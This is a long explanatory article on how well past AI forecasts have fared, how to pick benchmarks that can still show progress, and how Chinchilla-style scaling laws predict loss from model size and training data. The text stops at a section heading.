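Steinhardt used first-order reasoning to describe the language models of 2030. He expected them to surpass people at programming, hacking and mathematics, to produce words about five times as fast as a person thinks them, and to work for the equivalent of several human days before someone had to reset or redirect them. Most of this can't be scored for another three years, but mathematics is ahead of the crowd forecast he cited, which put AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. That happened in 2025. He also made a checkable forecast, giving even odds that a 2030 model would prove more of five randomly chosen combinatorics theorems than the median mathematics professor at one Californian university, and do so faster than most.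 He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model would be assembling a scale-model Ferrari by then, which fits the pattern of slow progress in robotics from older surveys.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted the next five years of AI developments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got everything right, with some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which hadn't happened when the article was written.

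The verdict comes from a friendly judge, Scott Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo on another scenario. Narrative forecasts are also easy to grade generously, because readers remember the sentences that came true. The misses are still informative. The game and the export controls came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and the social harm came later or not at all.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

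The other scenario was *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It runs from clumsy AI assistants in 2025 to machines far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that so much detail makes any story less likely to come true as a whole.

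In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The team averaged over categories of prediction because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it didn't want those to dominate the result. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

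Some of the predictions were much too high. The scenario had models solving 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI was speeding up the software side of AI research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, someone involved in the grading explained that the speedup prediction scored so badly mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level, and much less because growth had been slow.

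A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the main series of these measurements. Time horizons grew at the pace predicted by the team's central forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on its published graph. The two comparisons differ because the graph contained an error.

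The scenario's descriptions were more accurate than many of its numbers. It predicted that computer-using assistants would struggle to find regular users in 2025 while coding agents began to change programmers' work, and both happened. But it underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. Todd notes that it predicted the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion.

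Individual enthusiasts did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. But if the September 2026 proof is correct, AI solved one less than a year after his deadline, while the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Scoring a yes-or-no question gives no credit for being close, so judging whose expectations were more accurate requires looking at the dates as well as the score.

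Todd's rule is that whatever the heads of AI companies promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen months. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, so another company forecast will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a carefully defined version of that forecast about a 6% chance.

Crowd forecasts have also been too early. In 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was about 2026. In July 2026 it was August 2028. Over a longer period, such forecasts moved sharply closer, and Sarma and colleagues describe a shift from about fifty years away to five. The recent delay may be partly due to the question's criteria, which require a single system to pass a strict conversation test and learn an old Atari game, among other things. A model could be able to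 do all of this for some time before anyone tested it.

Sceptics' forecasts can be checked in the same way. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the recent progress in mathematics. Marcus called that "pure fantasy", according to Todd, and he now appears to have been wrong. Also in 2025, Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup in September 2026, and that an analysis in July found AI systems level with superforecasters. Cowen's forecast is plainly closer, though the question isn't quite settled, because professionals still beat the bots in the spring contest described in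 Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully" improving itself at the end of 2027. The forecast has a date, but the word "meaningfully" will make it hard to grade.

### The 2025 survey and the expert panel

The fullest recent test is a survey of forecasts for 2025 that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, with 421 respondents (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes most of them as early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030, so this group seemed especially likely to overestimate progress.

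The survey's median forecasts were very close on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. This helped late respondents, who had a much smaller increase left to predict. The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Several people assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish an alarming score, so they forecast what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

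The same enthusiasts badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be bringing in a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the real figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also multiplied by only two or three, when revenue actually grew 4.8 times, so even the correct starting point would have given them at most $19.2 billion.

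They also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge skill well. Many forecasters had argued that models wouldn't invent new kinds of weapon, which was correct as far as Epoch AI's reviewer knew. But they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving useful help to someone with only basic training.

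Cotra came third of the 421. She scored her own forecasts on Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new edition, whose questions resolve at the end of the year.

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. They have less of a stake in fast progress, and their forecasts have again been too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% for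 the end of 2025. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. Several earlier models had solved only one each, but between them they had solved three different problems. The leap was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, though the experts' forecast was still too low.

A second miss became clear within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest tasks that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The best figure when the survey opened was an hour and a half. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*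 (2026).

The panel's best-known forecast, the experts' median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, can't be scored yet. It refers to the year when most panelists will agree that such a system exists, and the experts put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%. Wording matters when interpreting this panel's forecasts. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) shows that the institute changed the text after readers objected to how an early report presented its scenario question as a set of probabilities.

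### Which way the errors run

The table collects the main results. "Too slow" means that events moved faster than the forecast.

| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI writes a sorting program | About 2026 | 2021 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Too slow |
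| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI beats people at Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| McAleese, February 2023 | GPT-4 on MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% | Too slow |
| McLau | Millennium problem solved in 2025 | 60% chance | Did not happen | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
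| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
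| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Panel experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
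| Panel superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |

Twelve of the eighteen forecasts were too slow, four were too fast and two were close. This doesn't mean the next forecast has a two-in-three chance of being too slow, because many of the results share a cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and people are more likely to write up a forecast that was too slow than one that was about right.

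Another reason the errors are lopsided in size is that the best score on a fixed test can only go up. When the best score on MATH was 7%, a forecast of 13% could be at most 6 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. A sensible median forecast can therefore still produce a few very large misses on one side. Forecasters can allow for this by leaving more probability on high scores, which doesn't require raising the median.

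Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on who makes them. People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it were about right on benchmarks in 2025, while broader panels' forecasts were still too low. The close followers' one overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, which the *AI 2027* team also overestimated. The score was already 72% when o3 appeared, and several respondents expected the rapid climb to continue to about 90%.

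The accuracy of forecasts has depended as much on the kind of question. Revenue has exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts, including those in *AI 2027*, though it may not exceed Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026. Effects outside the AI companies have been slower or smaller. Public concern barely moved in 2025, the feared surge in propaganda didn't happen, and most forecasters were right to expect no large change in GDP or employment by now. Use at work falls between the two. The panel expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

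A reasonable forecast of next year's test scores starts from the recent rate of improvement, takes the median of several people's estimates and leaves generous room for higher scores. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than its recent growth rate would have predicted. Forecasts that depend on firms reorganising their work or voters changing their minds should start much closer to no change.

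## Choosing tests that would show new capabilities

A forecast of next year's scores is useful only if the test can still distinguish between next year's models. Many tests can't do this for long. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models from several developers, lists 38 individual tests in its *AI Model Evaluations* and marks 15 as "Legacy". These include Humanity's Last Exam, which dates from early 2025 and was meant to be the last academic test of its kind.

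A test is likely to stay useful if the best models are well below the highest achievable score and its tasks were not in their training data. The grading should be reliable, with a human score for comparison, and the test should stay unchanged long enough for two generations of models to take it. It should also be clearly related to the skill being forecast. Few tests meet all six conditions, so forecasters choose which weakness to accept.

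### Room below the ceiling

MMLU, the multiple-choice test from the early forecasting tournaments, has become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to its ceiling for it to separate them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when guessing would earn 25%, and that GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2% by 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range in which the differences could be noise, and companies have stopped reporting the score.

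MMLU took about four years to reach that state, but FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, took 14 months. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores come from different sets, because Epoch AI published a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026. The correction was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

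The correction accounts for little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved about 9% of the valid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the corrected set, and Astra came out eight weeks after Sol.

Someone who chose this test in July 2025 because it had 95 points of room would have overestimated how long that room would last, so it helps to look at a test's latest gain as well. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of research work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra added another 9 points in November. A forecast for the end of 2027 shouldn't depend on that test still having room.

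Scores can also bunch well below 100%. In OpenAI's September table, six models from three companies score between 67.4% and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, a programming test. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small and cheap model, is only 0.3 points behind Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests technical work on a computer's command line, Flash scores 19.1% and Astra scores 57.9%. The six models may be about equally good at what DeepSWE measures, or many of the remaining tasks may be faulty. Either way, Terminal-Bench is more likely to show that the next model is better.

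The number of tasks matters too. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, the standard error of its score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so Astra's score of 57.9% has a standard error of about 6 points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of less than one and a half tasks. The uncertainty in the gap is smaller than in either score because both models attempted the same tasks, but the lead is still too small to base a forecast on. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the effect of chance on the attempts but not on the selection of tasks.

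### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of software engineering. It has 500 real bugs from public projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes the project's tests. By December 2025, scores had become close. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 coding benchmark problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems (contamination). It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

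The audit is also relevant to some of the missed forecasts. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty, so a programmer who never made a mistake might have scored only about 84%, less than either *AI 2027* or the AI Digest survey had forecast. A model could still score higher, because a faulty test may accept some correct solutions, and a model that remembers the project's original fix can pass where a good new fix would fail. But this makes high scores harder to interpret, since a model could gain the last 15 points by remembering more of the original fixes.

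SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks in four programming languages, looked like the natural successor, but it also turned out to have broken tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* put GPT-5.2 at around 55% on it. Broken tasks matter less at that level than near the top, where they make up much of what the models still fail.

One way to check for contamination is to test a model on tasks newer than its training data. ExploitBench asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that those vulnerabilities might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second edition from ones found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new edition, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5% in the launch table. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder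 to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Still, a forecaster who saw only the 100% score could have wrongly concluded that Astra had no room left to improve at this skill.

Keeping the tasks secret also gives a test some protection. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Its 132 tasks are private, but this also means outsiders can't check them for faults. The faults in SWE-bench Verified are now so well known partly because outsiders could read its tasks.

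### Partial credit, judges and human scores

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can do a job on a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, with "partial score" in the label. If a model completes nine of a task's ten steps but never saves the file, it scores 90% with partial credit and zero under a full-completion rule. With an average partial score of 72.6%, the full-completion rate could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. The gap can be large in practice, as Astra's two scores on Agents' Last Exam show.

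Partial credit is better for tracking progress because it shows a model getting closer to finishing tasks it can't yet complete. For forecasting whether a job can be handed over, it's better to count only fully completed tasks, since if a model gets nine of ten steps right, someone still has to find and fix the one it missed. Forecasters using OSWorld 2.0 should also specify which tasks count. Astra's score comes from an offline subset, which leaves out jobs on live websites.

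Sometimes a model does what it was asked but breaks something else along the way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AutomationBench-AA, which tests for this with 657 private office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to achieve and guardrails, which are things the model must leave intact. A model that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved. A program checks the final state of the simulated applications, so the score doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks.

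A slide deck or a memo needs a judge. For AA-Briefcase, its test of business projects, Artificial Analysis uses language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges, partly to limit any bias a judge might have toward its own company's models. Scores rose slightly when Artificial Analysis upgraded its grading models in August 2026. Changing the judges can change scores even when the tested models stay the same, so a test's version includes its judges as well as its tasks.

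Human scores help readers interpret a model's percentage. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, experts with doctorates score 65%, and skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. Astra scores 96.0%, far above both, which leaves little room for the test to measure further improvement. Human baselines get more expensive as tasks get longer. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it may be hard to find people with jobs who can spare a month. Tests of the longest tasks may therefore lack a human score, in which case the forecast can only compare models with one another.

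It is easy to overlook which version of a test a score comes from. The best score on the original OSWorld was 72.6% at the end of 2025, and Astra scored the same on OSWorld 2.0 in September 2026. A chart that labelled both scores "OSWorld" would show a flat line, even though the two versions have different tasks. Terminal-Bench has also changed quickly. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis switched to version 2.1, which has 89 tasks, and by November it was using version 4.0, which has 66.

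An otherwise sound test can measure something slightly different from the skill in question. ScreenSpot-Pro measures how well a model understands what is on a screen, and OpenAI's best score on it rose from 64.2% with GPT-5.1 to 92.7% with Astra. To use a computer, an agent has to find the right button, but it also has to know when to press it and notice when pressing it did nothing.

### Tests that only the developer can run

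OpenAI designed GDPval to measure how well models do paid work. *GDPval* describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experts in each occupation wrote the tasks and then compared finished work from models and professionals. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 beat or matched the professionals 38.8% of the time and that, four months later, GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time. Outsiders could partly check such claims because OpenAI published 220 tasks with their files and offered a public grading service.

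Its successor, GDPval v2, is an internal OpenAI benchmark with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, with 22% fewer output tokens. The gain may be real, but no one outside the company can check whether the tasks are fair or whether the grading favours OpenAI's style of writing. Because the benchmark is internal, a forecast about GDPval v2 would partly be a forecast about what OpenAI decides to publish.

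LifeVal, one of the few tests of everyday errands, has the same weakness. OpenAI released its results on 2 November 2026. To choose the tasks, OpenAI started with official surveys of how people spend their time and asked 3,995 people what they would want an assistant to do. About 100 users then wrote tasks and marking rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. These users had to know their subject. For example, someone who proposed a financial-planning task was expected to have worked with a financial adviser for several years, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

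In one LifeVal task, the model has to choose a kindergarten that fits a family's budget and commute after a move. Astra scored 93.1% on that task, and its overall score was 80%, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı*. GPT-6.2 Sol has since done better than Astra at about a seventh of the cost, by OpenAI's account. The overall score rose by about 31 points in nine months, and fewer than 20 points remain, so LifeVal may be close to saturated by the middle of 2027.

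ITHome's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* notes that outsiders don't have the full set of tasks, the grading code, the margins of error or a reproducible leaderboard. It also reports that OpenAI used LifeVal for a year to track and improve its models on everyday tasks. This is a sensible way to build a product, but it weakens the test as evidence, because models repeatedly improved against one set of tasks should do better on those tasks than on others.

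Developers' private tests are hard to avoid because they sometimes cover products that outside evaluators don't. When OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Sol into the ordinary Chat tab, it reported that the model followed 78.1% of especially difficult instructions, up from 62.5%, and scored 71.7% on understanding images, up from 47.4%. Exame notes that these are the company's own comparisons and don't guarantee how the model will handle any particular photo or conversation. These results are still more relevant to a Chat user than a score from a programming harness.

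Developers who run public tests still choose the conditions and which results to feature. OpenAI's September page gives each model's highest score across levels of reasoning effort. If the scores at five levels differed only by chance, the highest would usually be above the model's true average.

Independent results can change what a forecaster concludes from a developer's announcement. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that writes cleaner code. On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on its Coding Agent Index, and that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of Sol's loss came from a 14-point drop on one component, where it more often left key facts out of its answers. Astra's code could be cleaner without raising its score, but a forecaster who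 read only the announcement would have expected the score to rise.

Artificial Analysis also keeps some of its tasks private, and it has developed tests with companies such as Google DeepMind and the legal software firm Harvey. But it runs competing models under the same conditions and published a disappointing result on launch day. Both are good reasons to give its numbers more weight.

### A tracking panel

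The table has one or two tests for each skill. Some cells give a ranking or a gain instead of a score, which is useful for judging the direction of progress but not the level of performance. September scores may already be out of date, since GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 came later.

| Skill | Test | What a task looks like | Best result in late 2026 | Who reported it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
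| Expert knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | A specialist's question in science or the humanities | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, September) | OpenAI, a competitor | Public questions; a revised edition exists |
| Expert knowledge | HLE-Diamond | The same kind of question, from a revised set of 1,000 | Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second | Artificial Analysis, independent | Public questions |
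| Research mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | A research-level problem with a checkable answer | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI, developer | Saturated |
| Research mathematics | Open problems | Improve a published result, such as the bound on gaps between primes | Bound lowered from 240 to 186 with Astra's help | OpenAI, developer, with a published proof | The company picks which results to announce |
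| Software engineering | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A complex technical job on the command line | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September) | OpenAI, developer | Only 66 tasks |
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0, offline set | A job of several steps on a desktop computer | 72.6% with partial credit (GPT-6 Astra, September) | OpenAI, developer | Unfinished jobs earn points |
| Professional work | GDPval v2 | A long project in consulting, finance or design | GPT-6.2 Astra, 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, developer | Private to OpenAI |
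| Professional work | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Lay out a circuit board or compute legal fees | GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, via IBTimes UK, developer | The main score gives partial credit |
| Scientific workflows | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | A research workflow in biology, physics or another science | GPT-6.2 Astra, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra's 64.6% | OpenAI, developer; Artificial Analysis also ranks it first | Only 70 tasks, and scores are rising fast |
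| Factual accuracy | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | A factual question in law, medicine or another field | Claude Fable 5.2 most accurate; GPT-6.2 Astra second | Artificial Analysis, independent | Accuracy alone doesn't count wrong guesses |
| Everyday errands | LifeVal | Find a suitable kindergarten after moving | Above 80% (GPT-6.2 Sol) | OpenAI, developer | Private, and OpenAI used it to improve its models |

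The best mathematics test has no room left to show improvement, so forecasters need to use unsolved problems, which have no answer key for a model to have memorised. For more than a decade, for example, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186. Mathematicians suspect the true number is 2, so further progress is possible. However, outsiders hear about the successes and seldom learn how many problems the model failed to solve. A forecaster could correct for this by naming a few open problems in advance.

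Measuring factual accuracy takes two numbers. Artificial Analysis measures how many of 3,000 questions a model gets right and, separately, how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It calls the second number the hallucination rate and gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for Sol. If a model answered half the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 59% of the other 1,500, it would give 885 false answers. A new model could learn more facts but still guess just as often when it doesn't know, and many users would notice only the guessing.

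For scientific work, LifeSciBench is worth watching alongside Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes questions about weighing incomplete evidence and deciding what to do next in biological research. Astra nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench-Science but gained only 0.4 points on LifeSciBench. Models may have improved much faster at carrying out workflows than at scientific judgment, though two tests are too few to be sure.

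Most rows depend on OpenAI's own results, but some have independent alternatives. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science itself, and its AA-Briefcase can stand in for GDPval v2.

### One index or several tests

A composite index combines several tests into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1, uses nine tests in four categories that count equally:

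$$I = 0.25K + 0.25C + 0.25S + 0.25G$$

*K* is knowledge work, *C* coding, *S* science and *G* general knowledge, which includes the hallucination rate. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The index also comes with a cost per task, which fell from $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra to $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

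The main argument for an index is that one bad test can't change it much. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so if leaked answers raised a model's score on it by 10 points, the index would rise by only one point. Random errors in different tests also partly cancel. A developer would find it hard to game an index by training for a single benchmark. An index is also a reasonable way to answer a broad question, such as whether OpenAI's next model will be better overall than Anthropic's.

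But the same averaging can hide what changed. A gain of 5 points could mean 5 points in every category, or 20 in one category and none in the others. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 on the Intelligence Index while standing still on the Coding Agent Index. (The latter is a separate composite, so the coding quarter of the main index may have moved.)

An index can also miss a change if none of its tests measure it. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9, but in the same OpenAI table, Astra's score on AutomationBench was more than twice Sol's.

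The tests that make up an index change too. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 replaced saturated knowledge tests with harder business ones, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on it, with 51. Further versions followed in June, August and the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 and about 57 on version 5.0.1, so a chart that combined scores from the two versions would show the same model getting worse. To measure progress, a forecaster should compare old and new models on the same version. Epoch AI's index accounts for changing tests by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together.

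For a forecast about a particular job, a single test, even a noisy one, is usually better than an index of many tests. An accountant who wants to know whether next year's ChatGPT will build a reliable valuation workbook learns little from an index that gives physics problems a 10% weight. A spreadsheet test scored on complete and correct workbooks would be more useful, along with a few of the accountant's own old workbooks that no AI company has seen.

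## Predicting skills from training compute

Benchmarks measure models that already exist, but developers want to predict the results of an expensive training run before they start it. They can closely estimate the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, on average. The loss falls so regularly as training grows that researchers can estimate it from far smaller runs. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to use the loss to predict a particular skill, such as proving a theorem or reconciling two spreadsheets.

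### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this to the final losses:

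$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text.

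The table applies the formula to GPT-3 and to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

GPT-3's data term is four times its size term, so by this formula more text would have helped it much more than more parameters. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget but a quarter of its parameters, and Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

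(The 2.00 is an estimate for a model of GPT-3's size trained on DeepMind's text. OpenAI used other text, so its own measurements aren't comparable.)

The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They noticed that the original constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed that the main cause was a setting that made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding added to the error, because shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

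Besiroglu and colleagues put *E* at 1.817, *A* at 482, *B* at 2,085, α at 0.348 and β at 0.366, which agrees with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With these values, the formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The correction changes the prediction for GPT-3 by less than 0.01 but roughly halves the predicted gap between the two models, from 0.066 to 0.035.

Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than the constants in its formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the advice robust, since it depends mostly on the two exponents being about equal. The formula is weaker as a forecasting tool. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it by predicting the loss of larger models from smaller ones, the errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

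Developers also have reasons to ignore the advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may train a smaller model on much more text, because each answer will then cost less. So an outsider who knew the training budget for the next ChatGPT model still couldn't work out its size.

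### How much a little loss is worth

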